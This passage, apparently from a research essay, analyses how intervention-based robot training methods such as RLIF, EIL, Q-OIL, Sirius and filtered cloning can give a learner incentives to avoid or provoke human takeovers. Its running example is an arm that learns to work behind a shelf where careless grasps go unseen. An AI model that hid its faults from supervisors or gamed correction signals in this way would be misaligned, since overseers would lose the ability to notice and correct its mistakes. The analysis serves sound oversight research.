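HG-DAgger's loss has no term that penalizes intervention, so the other two questions hardly arise. RLIF's has one, and its critic passes the penalty back to earlier actions, so the incentive depends on the third question. The answer to that is mostly determined by the robot's surroundings. Almost any agent can cause an intervention by making mistakes, but few experiments let it get out of the supervisor's sight or reach.

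### When silence counts as approval

The model car that wove less through the sharp corner than HG-DAgger's had learned by Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method that Spencer and colleagues proposed. EIL learns a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. The log supplies three kinds of constraint on the scores:

- Where the person let the learner carry on, the learner's action must score no higher than a threshold B.
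- The learner's last few actions before a takeover must score above B.
- Where the person had control, the person's action must score lower than every other action in that state.

Training reduces the total amount by which the scores violate these constraints. In the car tests, the last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. In the peg log, with a one-step window, pressing would have to score above B, and carrying and tilting at or below it. With a two-step window, tilting would also have to score above B.

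Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the score resembles a critic but lacks a critic's defining property, a link between the score of one step and the score of the next. A takeover therefore affects only the steps inside the window.

Within the window, the incentive resembles the penalty's. Suppose the arm chooses between the shelf route and the watched route ten steps before it grasps a part. The supervisor objects to six in ten of the grasps they see, but sees only one in ten of those behind the shelf. Of 100 turns into view, 60 would lead to a takeover and count as bad, compared with 6 of 100 turns behind the shelf.

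Spencer and colleagues first aim to violate as few constraints as possible, then replace that goal with a smoother measure for training. Under the first goal, the turn into view should score above B, because that violates 40 constraints instead of 60. The turn behind the shelf should score at or below B, because that violates 6 instead of 94, so the policy would go behind the shelf. If it made the choice 20 steps before the grasp, both turns would fall outside the window and count as good, and neither would have an advantage.

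This happens because EIL gives an action the supervisor didn't see the same label as one the supervisor approved. Spencer and colleagues regard the incentive as a strength that HG-DAgger lacks. But EIL rewards staying where nobody intervenes, which is the same as behaving well enough only if the supervisor sees everything and steps in immediately, as their theory assumes.

In simulation, the car learned best from an automated supervisor that intervened moderately readily. A strict supervisor left the car few chances to make instructive mistakes. A very lenient one almost never intervened, so the car received neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. In another test, the supervisor was a trained network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images. It mislabelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving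 early. A supervisor with a partly blocked view would probably make similar errors, but nearly all of them would be bad states labelled as good.

### Predicting the takeover

In MILE, short for "model-based intervention learning", the takeover is something for the learner to predict. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person decides whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, by comparing what he or she would do with what the robot will probably do. The chance of a takeover is

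P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̂ − k)

Here a_h is the action the person has in mind, Q̂ is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and k is the effort of intervening. The function Φ turns any number into a probability.

Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid learning Q separately. They assume that people choose better actions more often, and specifically that the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. They then use the robot's policy in place of the person's, and a second network to represent what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict when the person took over, and the other half is the cloning loss on the person's actions.

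Suppose the person expects the arm to keep pressing, lifting is the only alternative, and k is 1. A policy that assigns lifting a probability of 0.8 implies a 0.55 probability of a takeover, and one that assigns it 0.95 implies 0.93. If the log records a takeover, the prediction loss is 0.59 for the first policy and 0.07 for the second, so training moves the policy towards lifting. If the log records no takeover, the losses are 0.80 and 2.71, so training moves the policy towards pressing.

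So the timing of interventions affects what the policy learns, even though the loss does not penalize interventions. A log full of takeovers can give as low a loss as a log with none if the networks predict both equally well. Each step also has its own loss, and nothing from later steps is passed back to earlier ones. By the definition used here, MILE has no direct incentive to avoid oversight.

The method can still learn the wrong thing from a supervisor who isn't looking. Its model includes the effort of intervening but not the chance that the supervisor sees the robot, so it treats every step without a takeover as evidence that the robot's expected action was nearly as good as the supervisor's. A careless grasp that went uncorrected behind the shelf would therefore make the policy more careless. But turning towards the shelf and turning into view would both count as acceptable, so training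 would not favour the shelf because it hid the grasp.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks, with one round of 15 episodes and interventions in fewer than 30% of the steps. MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to the same model that MILE assumes, so the test favoured it. RLIF gave unreliable results with the same number of interventions, possibly because it had too few samples to learn from.

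### Paying for the person's actions

A designer who wants the learner to value good corrections might simply reward them. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, considered giving a reward of +1 to each human action and −1 to each action that the person overrode. The second half turned out to be impractical. An overridden action never happens, so the log has no next state for it, and the critic cannot update its estimate without one. (RLIF avoids this problem by penalizing the last action the robot did carry out.)

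That left a reward of +1 for every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much people intervened. Peng and colleagues say this was because the agent could collect the most reward by always behaving badly, so that people would always take over. With γ at 0.9, permanent human control would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. They give no measurements for this experiment, but the mechanism is the same as the intervention penalty's, with the sign reversed.

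Their solution, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), sets the critic's estimates directly instead of paying a reward. For each step of a takeover, training minimizes

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

where a_h is the person's action and a_n is the action the agent proposed at the same moment. For all steps, with or without a takeover, the critic also makes the usual update with the reward left out:

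Q(s, a) ← γ max Q(s′, a′)

In the peg log, suppose the arm's policy had selected pressing again at step 4. Lifting in state s₄ is then labelled +1 and pressing −1. The update propagates the +1 to earlier steps, so the critic's estimates move towards 0.9 for the arm's bad third move, 0.81 for tilting the peg and 0.73 for carrying it. The −1 does not propagate as long as the critic gives another action in s₄ a higher value, because the update uses only the maximum.

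By this arithmetic, PVP gives some credit to moves that led to a correction, but the effect is small for two reasons. The label applies to lifting the peg in s₄ whether a person or the arm does it, so an arm that has learned to lift gains nothing more from a takeover. The labels also don't add up over time as rewards do. The agent still has some incentive to reach states in which people have shown it what to do, but this is weaker than an incentive to be taken over.

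The results fit this reading. In a driving simulator, people controlled the car for 37% of the training steps with PVP, and the finished policy reached its destination in 86% of test runs. With HG-DAgger, the figures were 76% and 4.5%. When Peng and colleagues stopped PVP from passing values back, its success rate dropped to 22%, which shows how much the learning depends on that step. They repeated the runs of the comparison methods less often than those of PVP because each needed a person, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

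### Corrections under the task reward

Another option is to neither reward nor penalize the takeover. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called HIL-SERL, which uses the same off-policy algorithm as RLIF. The reward is 1 when a trained classifier recognizes the finished task and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks.

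Corrections matter because of where the program stores them. The robot's own steps go into one dataset. The person's steps go into both that dataset and a second one that holds the demonstrations, and every training batch takes half its steps from each. If the first dataset holds 10,000 steps and the second 2,000, training uses each of the person's steps six times as often as each of the robot's.

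Any incentive must then come from the task reward, which can make an arm wait for help if the person is more likely to finish the job. In principle, HIL-SERL's critic, like RLIF's, leaves out overrides, so its estimate for pressing the peg depends on what the arm could do afterwards, not on what the person did. But early in training, a neural network may not distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values and training becomes unstable. This is probably because the critic credits the arm with successes only the person could achieve. If so, the arm would temporarily have an incentive to get into the kind of trouble people rescue it from.

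The finished HIL-SERL policies showed no sign of this. They succeeded in every test trial on all the tasks, which included inserting memory cards and fitting a timing belt, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. The imitation policies, most of them trained with HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes and interventions, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. Interventions in HIL-SERL fell to zero by the end of training, but that is weak evidence by itself, since the operators deliberately stepped in less as the policy improved. The test trials are better evidence that the arm hadn't come to rely on help.

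The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines task outcomes and corrections differently. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP for training a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator may correct mistakes along the way.
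2. A second network learns to predict, from all the attempts so far, how many steps remain until success.
3. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with an extra input that marks whether each action turned out better than predicted. In use, the robot always receives the "better" mark.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, gives every human correction the positive mark, whatever its estimated quality. The mark raises the probability of the person's action in that situation and does not affect earlier steps. This method works much like HG-DAgger's copying and also depends on good corrections.

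Predicting the remaining steps could lead the method to favor mistakes that prompt a takeover, because the network learns from how attempts ended, and a rescued attempt can end in success. Suppose the arm alone usually needs 60 more steps to finish, while a person who takes over needs 20. If the arm fumbles for five steps and the person then takes over, the attempt succeeds after 25 steps, 35 fewer than predicted, and the method could mark the fumble as a good action. Counting every takeover as a failed attempt would prevent this, but the failure label would then act as an intervention penalty.

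Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Those figures are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed or whether any fumbles received a positive mark.

### A bonus with nowhere to go

Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues based on their study of human supervisors, adds a small bonus, b, to the task reward for every human action. A bonus of this kind failed in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment. In Q-OIL, it is meant to make the learner try the corrections and keep what works, because they are usually helpful but too poor to copy strictly.

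An ordinary critic would spread the bonus back to earlier steps. In the peg log, let b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the run ends after step 5 without a task reward, and the policy would now repeat the person's moves in states s₄ and s₅. The second column below shows what a single critic would learn.

| Step | One critic | Two critics: task | Two critics: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the arm carries the peg | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
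| 2, the arm tilts it | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, the arm presses it against the rim | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, the person lifts it | 0.19 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5, the person straightens it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The single critic has learned to assign positive value to mistakes that prompt the person to intervene. It gives the bad press a value of 0.17, nearly as high as the lift that repaired it. A careful approach that needed no correction would have earned 0 until the arm first completed the task.

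Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which make the updates

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the second, optimistic critic, which takes its estimate of future rewards from the first critic. Because the first critic never receives a bonus, the bonus raises the estimate for the person's action in the state where the person took it, but doesn't affect the estimates for earlier states. The task reward still propagates all the way back. Farquhar and colleagues' camera experiment similarly stopped the agent from planning for later rewards, but it applied the short horizon to every reward, whereas here it applies only to the bonus.

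The policy's loss also includes a cloning term on the person's actions, with a weight of about 0.1. When the bonus is 0, Q-OIL is the same as a simpler method that combines this cloning term with reinforcement learning, so the effect of the bonus is easy to isolate.

To show the leak, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a simple Q-learning agent to cross a 20-by-20 grid, with an unreliable expert stepping in. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited. This erased the differences in value that should have led the agent to the goal, and it got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

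On three simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL's success rate changed little as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, with or without the cloning term. The version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew and failed at the high end.

The discount factor explains why even small bonuses can cause trouble. These experiments used a γ of 0.99, so a bonus of 0.01 at every step of endless human control would be worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as completing the task at once. A bonus of 0.5 would be worth 50. Real takeovers end, but a single critic still adds up the bonuses it receives. With two critics, the bonus can add at most b to any estimate.

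The sweep reports success rates, so it doesn't show directly whether the single-critic agents provoked more takeovers. They could have, because the simulated supervisor was the progress-based one, which steps in more often when the robot stalls. But success would also fall if the inflated estimates kept the agents from finding the way to the goal, as they did in the grid.

The version with two critics still has two weaknesses. First, Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network extends the bonus to similar situations. A camera image from just before a takeover looks much like one from just after it, so some of the bonus may still reach the robot's own last moves. Second, the bonus can be slow to fade. They argue that it fades by itself because interventions become a smaller share of the data as the robot improves. But if people control 1,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none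 afterwards, their share is still 10% after 10,000 steps and reaches 1% only after 100,000.

### Q-OIL with people and real robots

Four people then supervised simulated arms on two tasks, lifting a block and moving a can. Each person trained each of six methods once on each task, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned part of the tasks. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps.

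HIL-SERL can learn, since it reached perfect scores elsewhere with hours of training on real robots, so its failure here shows that it learns too slowly to succeed within the short step limits. Four people are too few to say much about differences between supervisors. None of them worked with the single-critic version, so this study does not test whether separating the critics matters with human supervisors.

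One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the comparison methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

The last tests used two-armed robots controlled by a pretrained vision-language-action model. Teegavarapu and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small second policy to adjust the robots' movements. They compared Q-OIL with the method without the bonus.

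| | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket, success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success | 30% | 70% |
| Same task, share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 test runs per policy, and the gap between the policies is too large to be luck in the testing. The coffee result comes from only 10 runs per policy, and if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about 18% of the time. Each policy also seems to come from a single training run, so retraining might change either result.

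Q-OIL gave the robot's learner a bonus for what people did during takeovers, yet takeovers became rarer. On the backpack task there were 17 with the bonus and 36 without it. If the learner had credited much of the bonus to the moves that caused the takeovers, we would expect takeovers to become more common.

### Seeking and avoiding

The table answers the three questions for each method, with HG-DAgger and RLIF included for comparison. The fourth column lists what the agent could do in the published tests to change the chance of an intervention without doing the task any better. The last column gives the incentive that follows from the answers.

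| Method | Term for the intervention? | Does it reach earlier actions? | Could the agent change the chance? | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | no | no | yes, by driving badly | none |
| RLIF | −1 before a takeover | yes, through the critic | yes, by working badly | avoid takeovers |
| EIL | "good" and "bad" labels | only inside a fixed window | yes, by driving badly | avoid takeovers, within the window |
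| MILE | a prediction loss | no | yes, by working badly | none |
| PVP | +1 and −1 labels on actions | the +1 does | yes, by driving badly | weak pull towards corrected states |
| HIL-SERL | no | only the task reward does | yes, by getting stuck | whatever the task reward creates |
| RECAP | positive mark on corrections | the mark does not, the outcome does | yes, by fumbling | possibly to seek help that saves time |
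| Q-OIL, one critic | bonus for human actions | yes, through the critic | yes, by stalling | seek takeovers |
| Q-OIL, two critics | bonus for human actions | hardly | yes, by stalling | almost none from the bonus |

A short formula covers the cases in which a critic passes a value back. Suppose that an intervention carries a value v, positive or negative, and that an action n steps earlier changes the chance of the intervention by Δp. The critic's estimate for that action then changes by

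γⁿ · v · Δp

In the earlier shelf example, a careless grasp led to an objection 40% of the time in view and 4% of the time behind the shelf. If the arm turns towards the shelf 20 steps before the grasp and γ is 0.99, a penalty of −1 adds about 0.29 to the estimate for turning that way, which gives the arm a reason to hide. A bonus of +0.1 instead subtracts about 0.03, so the arm does better in full view. The bonus also favors a careless grasp there, because careless grasps are corrected four times as often as careful ones. A value of either sign therefore gives the learner a reason to seek or avoid the intervention itself.

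Q-OIL's second critic removes this effect for every action before the intervention. The correction still shows the learner what the person did and in which state. The design doesn't require a bonus, so a designer could treat a penalty the same way. In the peg log, the arm would still receive a penalty of 1 for pressing, but it would receive none for tilting, and it would gain nothing by turning towards the shelf long before the grasp.

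This protection also limits what the learner gets from the penalty. With the penalty blocked, it would learn not to press a tilted peg, but it would need the task reward to learn not to tilt the peg. Like Farquhar and colleagues' short-sighted agent, it could still gain from a single move that both spoils the grasp and covers the camera. RLIF has no task reward, so with its penalty blocked it would only learn to avoid the last move before a takeover, much like EIL with a window of one step. Separating the critics therefore suits methods that already have a way to measure success.

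Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the separation on a bonus, but no one seems to have published a test of it on a penalty. None of the experiments with these hybrid methods was designed to let the robot control what its supervisor could see, so they provide more evidence about seeking correction than about avoiding it. They were also short, with Q-OIL's longest simulated runs lasting 100,000 steps, far fewer than the Road Runner agent needed to get past the Blocker.

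## When does copying uncorrected behaviour amount to a penalty?

Cloning can teach a learner to avoid interventions even though its loss has no term for them. HG-DAgger doesn't give the learner a reason to avoid them, because it trains on takeover actions alone. But a learner can also clone its own behaviour. Suppose a robot arm works through a day of episodes, each a single run from start to finish. The program discards every episode in which a person stepped in and trains the policy on the arm's own actions in the rest. The loss is the same negative log-probability as in ordinary cloning, with no reward term, but the arm still learns whatever gets it corrected less often, which can include working where the supervisor cannot see.

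Filtering of this kind is common. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), a guide to choosing training data for robots, calls fine-tuning on successful runs perhaps the most straightforward and widely used way to adapt a policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a practical reason for filtering: negative examples can make the training of a language model fail catastrophically, while removing them gives an objective with an upper limit and keeps training stable. When a person is already supervising, it is convenient to count a run as successful if that person didn't have to step in.

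### From a filter to a policy gradient

Let u be 1 for an episode without an intervention and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the probability that the policy produces an episode with u = 1. A policy-gradient method with reward u changes the policy's weights θ in the direction that raises ρ fastest.

The probability of a whole episode is a product of many factors. Some are the policy's probabilities for its own actions. The others describe how the world responds, including whether the supervisor steps in, and don't depend directly on θ. The gradient is therefore

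∇ρ = E[u · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and E is the average over episodes that the current policy produces. Episodes with an intervention drop out because their u is 0.

The cloning loss L is the average of −Σ log π_θ(a | s) over the uncorrected episodes only. Averaging over those episodes is the same as multiplying by u, averaging over all episodes and dividing by ρ. So

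−∇L = E[u · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a | s)] / ρ = ∇ρ / ρ

A training step that lowers the cloning loss therefore moves the weights in the same direction as a step that raises the chance of going uncorrected. Dividing by ρ changes only the size of the step. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves this identity for any yes-or-no definition of success.

A penalty of −1 for each corrected episode also gives the same gradient. It subtracts 1 from every episode's reward, so 1 and 0 become 0 and −1, and the same actions still do better. RLIF's penalty is slightly different because it counts each takeover and discounts later ones, but both penalties reward the absence of interventions.

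The equality requires the episodes to come from the policy being trained. After one training step, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced them. If the program collects new episodes before every step, Russo shows that filtered cloning is REINFORCE with a different step size. If it takes many steps on the same episodes, the later steps move the policy towards a fixed target, the policy that chooses each action as often as it occurred in that state among the uncorrected episodes. These later steps are no longer policy-gradient steps, but reaching the target exactly never raises the chance of being corrected.

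Copying uncorrected behaviour matches a penalty less closely when the data comes from old logs or another robot's episodes. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarizes Qin and Springenberg's result that ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, and that this bound becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data.

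### Three rounds behind the shelf

In the two-route example, suppose the arm always grasps carelessly and goes behind the shelf half the time. A careless grasp has a 0.6 chance of going uncorrected on the watched route and a 0.96 chance on the unwatched route behind the shelf. Out of 100 episodes on each route, the filter keeps 60 watched episodes and 96 unwatched ones. A policy that fits the kept episodes exactly goes behind the shelf in 96 of 156 cases, or about 62%.

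Each new round of collecting, filtering and fitting multiplies the odds of the unwatched route by 0.96/0.6 = 1.6:

| | Episodes behind the shelf | Episodes without a correction | Grasps that deserve a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 78% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 62% | 82% | 40% |
| After round 2 | 72% | 86% | 40% |
| After round 3 | 80% | 89% | 40% |

The grasp has not improved. Cloning all the episodes, corrected or not, would have left the share at 50%, so the whole shift comes from filtering out the corrected ones.

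The gradients match the formula. ρ rises with p, the share behind the shelf, at a rate of 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. At the start, the cloning loss falls with p at a rate of 0.615/0.5 − 0.385/0.5 = 0.46, which is 0.36 divided by the initial ρ of 0.78.

Russo also proves that, in a choice with a single step, the relative gain from one exact round equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. Here that is (0.18/0.78)², or 5.3%, which matches the rise from 78% to 82%. If the supervisor saw the same fraction of grasps on both routes, the two success rates would be equal and the filter would not shift the route. A large change in the policy after an exact fit to the uncorrected episodes is therefore a warning sign, and checking for it needs no new episodes. The actions must differ a lot in how often they draw a correction, and a designer can check whether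 quality or visibility explains the difference.

A filter on corrections does teach the arm something about grasping when it also has careful grasps to copy. Suppose all four combinations of route and grasp start at 25%:

| Route and grasp | Goes uncorrected | Share after 3 rounds | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, careless | 60% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Watched, careful | 90% | 26% | 18% |
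| Unwatched, careless | 96% | 32% | 35% |
| Unwatched, careful | 99% | 35% | 47% |

After ten rounds, 65% of the grasps are careful, compared with 98% if the supervisor had seen everything. The filter quickly removes careless grasps made in full view, but behind the shelf it multiplies the odds of a careful grasp by only 1.03 per round. Careless grasps behind the shelf become more common than careful grasps in view.

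The drift toward the route behind the shelf is slower if the program keeps its episodes from earlier rounds. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a robot experiment with 20 rounds of 20 episodes each, in which the program kept only the episodes that reached the goal and added them to those from earlier rounds. If the arm's program accumulated its uncorrected episodes in the same way and fitted them exactly each time, the share behind the shelf would reach about 62%, 67% and 70% in three rounds instead of 62%, 72% and 80%. The old episodes slow the drift because they come from a policy that used the watched route more.

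*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that retrain on their own pictures after users have picked their favourites. If only picked pictures enter the training set, the expected reward rises to the highest level the first model could produce, and the variation in reward disappears. This happens even though the generator never receives a reward or a rejected picture. Mixing in a fixed set of data at every round prevents this and keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original.

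In the careless version of the route example, if half of each training set is fixed data with the original even split between the routes and the other half comes from the filter, the share of runs that go behind the shelf settles at about 61%. The arm also keeps relearning the careless grasp from the fixed half, so that data needs to show good work as well as the right route.

These calculations assume that the supervisor doesn't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences shift in response to what the generator shows them. A supervisor who sees fewer bad grasps each week might likewise watch less closely, which would make the filter select more strongly for behaviour that goes unseen.

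### Dropping the seconds before a takeover

Throwing out whole episodes wastes a lot of good data, so some methods remove only the part that probably led to the intervention. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, do this in a system called Sirius. A person takes over when needed, as in HG-DAgger, but the program keeps the robot's own steps as well. It sorts every step into one of four classes and gives each class a target share of the training:

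- Human interventions make up 50%.
- The original demonstrations keep their true share of the dataset.
- The 15 robot steps before each intervention get 0%.
- All other robot steps make up the remainder.

A step's weight is the target share of its class divided by that class's actual share. Suppose 10,000 steps include 2,000 from demonstrations, 1,000 from interventions, 500 from just before interventions and 6,500 other robot steps. Demonstration steps then get a weight of 1, intervention steps 5, steps just before interventions 0 and other robot steps about 0.46. Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which Liu and colleagues estimated as their operator's reaction time.

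Sirius is thus partly HG-DAgger, with extra weight on the human's actions, and partly filtered cloning of the robot's own actions. The second part can create an incentive to avoid oversight. If the arm turns towards one of the routes ten steps before a careless grasp, the filter keeps the turn into view in 60 of 100 episodes and the turn behind the shelf in 96. The program gives every robot step it keeps the same weight, so the turn behind the shelf again gets 1.6 times as much total weight. As with EIL's window, a turn 20 steps before the grasp would be too early for the filter to remove. Demonstrations that include the turn would also slow the drift towards the shelf.

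Liu and colleagues also expressed the same information as a reward, for a comparison with offline reinforcement learning. They gave +0.25 to intervention states, −0.25 to states just before an intervention and +1 for completing the task. The reinforcement learner did much worse, which they attribute to its failure to learn useful values from the data. A weight of zero and a negative reward can both express the judgement that the moves before a takeover were bad. The weight is easier to train with, but the incentives it creates are easier to overlook.

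Dropping those steps helped, since success fell when the researchers treated them as ordinary robot steps. Sirius also outperformed an earlier method, Intervention Weighted Regression, which puts all non-intervention steps in one class. However, each task had only one operator, and the length of the window depends on that person's reactions. If people wait for a stall, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, a longer window would catch more of the original faults, but it would also include earlier choices that affect what the supervisor can see.

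Another result from the same study supports the opposite conclusion. To save memory, Liu and colleagues capped the dataset at 500 episodes and tried five rules for what to discard. Only discarding the episodes with the fewest interventions first performed as well as keeping everything. They suggest that this rule preserves the most human corrections and a wider range of situations. In the route example, 100 careless episodes on each route would produce 40 corrected episodes in view and 4 behind the shelf. If only those 44 were kept, 91% of the dataset would use the watched route. Cloning would then favour staying in view if the turn lies outside the 15-step window.

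### Choosing the model that people correct least

A developer can also reintroduce the penalty after training by producing several models and keeping the one with the lowest intervention rate. The models may all be imitators with no incentive to avoid people. But through chance differences in training, one may grasp objects carefully in view of people, while another grasps them carelessly behind the shelf, where people can't see it. If people correct the careful model in 10% of episodes and the careless one in 4%, the developer keeps the careless one.

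This choice depends on whole episodes, so unlike a 15-step window, it can favour a turn towards the shelf however early it occurs. The effect grows with the number of models to choose from, because a larger group is more likely to contain one that people rarely see. Repeating the process by training new models from each winner would resemble the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues found could reward learners for changing their own data.

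Liu and colleagues reported that interventions became rarer over the rounds, but they chose among saved versions of their policy by how often each completed the task on its own. In simulation, they ran each version 100 times. On the real robot, they gave five versions five trials each and then tested the best one 32 times. A policy cannot score higher on such a test by escaping notice, as long as the scorer can see the result.

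### Comparing two actions in one state

Preference training can use the same takeovers without rewarding the policy when no takeover occurs. Jiang and colleagues, whose headset shows operators the robot's planned movement, keep querying the policy while the person has control. At each query, the program records the movement the policy would have made and the movement the robot made under the person's control, both from the same physical state. For single actions with log-probabilities, the simplest form of their preference loss is the same as the loss Frye and Feige used for their parent. It is the negative logarithm of the preferred action's share of the two actions' combined probability.

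Suppose that at step 4 of the peg log, the policy gives pressing a probability of 0.7 and lifting 0.2. The loss is 1.50, and it would be 0.25 if the two probabilities were swapped. Training therefore makes lifting more likely relative to pressing in that state. The comparison neither rewards nor penalizes reaching the state, and an episode without a takeover adds no pair.

Jiang and colleagues add a cloning loss on the original demonstrations. With five correction episodes per condition, their method succeeded in 70.3% of trials with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, and in 76.9% with another, compared with 57.8%. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not show how much the preference loss contributed.

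Such pairs are not always available. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that a real robot can seldom return to a state to try another action. They instead label the ten steps before each intervention undesirable and train the policy to make them less likely. They treat human corrections and the robot's other steps as desirable. This is also preference training, but the labels depend on whether an intervention followed, so it favours behaviour that goes unseen within the ten-step window. Jiang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by recording what the policy would have done, so the robot never has to carry out the rejected movement.

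*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each pair forwards from the takeover. It predicts the states that would have followed if the agent had kept control and applies the same preference, the human's action over the agent's, in all of them. The person judged only one state and may never have seen the others. The method applies the preference only from the takeover onwards, so it does not penalize the earlier choices that led there.

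Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, separate how people correct a robot from when they do. They used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behaviour. One set of preferences ranks the corrected movement above the robot's planned one. Another ranks earlier states above later ones as an intervention approaches, assuming that the person's opinion of the robot is falling. The first set was particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and the second was good for predicting corrections.

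Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot policy on these values. If someone did, the preferences about timing could make the robot avoid states that usually come before an intervention, whether the behaviour there was bad or just easy for the supervisor to notice.

In two methods that use same-state pairs, the pairs themselves do not reward avoidance, but the rest of the training might. *OHP-RL* (2026) combines the pairs with ordinary reinforcement learning, so any effect of the task reward remains. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also adjusts a critic to give poor segments lower values.

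### What was left out, and why?

The selection of data can have the same effect as a penalty in the loss formula, so reading the formula is not enough to find a hidden penalty. It also helps to check which data the method left out, and why.

HG-DAgger leaves out everything the robot did, corrected or not, so it cannot favour the robot's uncorrected actions this way. Discarding the oldest episodes when memory runs out does not favour them either, because episodes are dropped for their age and not because someone intervened. But leaving out an episode because someone corrected it makes all the behaviour in the remaining episodes more common, including anything that kept the supervisor from noticing a fault.

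The effect also depends on what the learner does with the remaining data. El Mhamdi and colleagues deleted interrupted steps so that their Q-learners would ignore interruptions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action separately, so having fewer examples of an action does not by itself lower its estimated value. Cloning instead learns how often each action occurs, so deleting the corrected examples before cloning the rest already penalizes being corrected.

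## What has been seen in language models?

Users often correct language models. Suppose a coding assistant writes a 40-line function. Intervention signals can come from the user, who may interrupt the assistant, reject the edit or complain, or from an automatic monitor that raises an alarm. If the user keeps the function but rewrites two faulty lines, the new version is correction data. Imitation makes the rewritten version more likely the next time someone asks for the same thing, while a penalty makes the original version less likely.

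When a person takes over a robot, they choose every recorded action, but when the user rewrites two lines of the 40-line function, the other 38 are still the model's own. Training the model to imitate the whole function therefore also reinforces any fault the user overlooked in those 38 lines, much as filtering reinforces uncorrected behaviour. Computing the loss only on the two changed lines avoids this.

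Some systems record whether a person accepted a model's output but discard the person's correction. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source plug-in that suggests code while a person types. It logs "accepted" if the person presses Tab, and "not accepted" if they do something else or do nothing for ten seconds. The record is therefore the same whether the person typed a better line or had left the keyboard.

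### Learning when to suggest nothing

RLinf's plug-in follows a method from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's own Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

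0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15, and one with a 20% chance is worth −0.05, so the model does best by showing the first and withholding the second.

The reward for acceptance keeps the model useful. With the penalty alone, a suggestion would score −0.25(1 − p), which is never above 0, so the model could do no better than suggest nothing. The simulated lunar lander avoided its penalty in the same way, by staying away from the ground.

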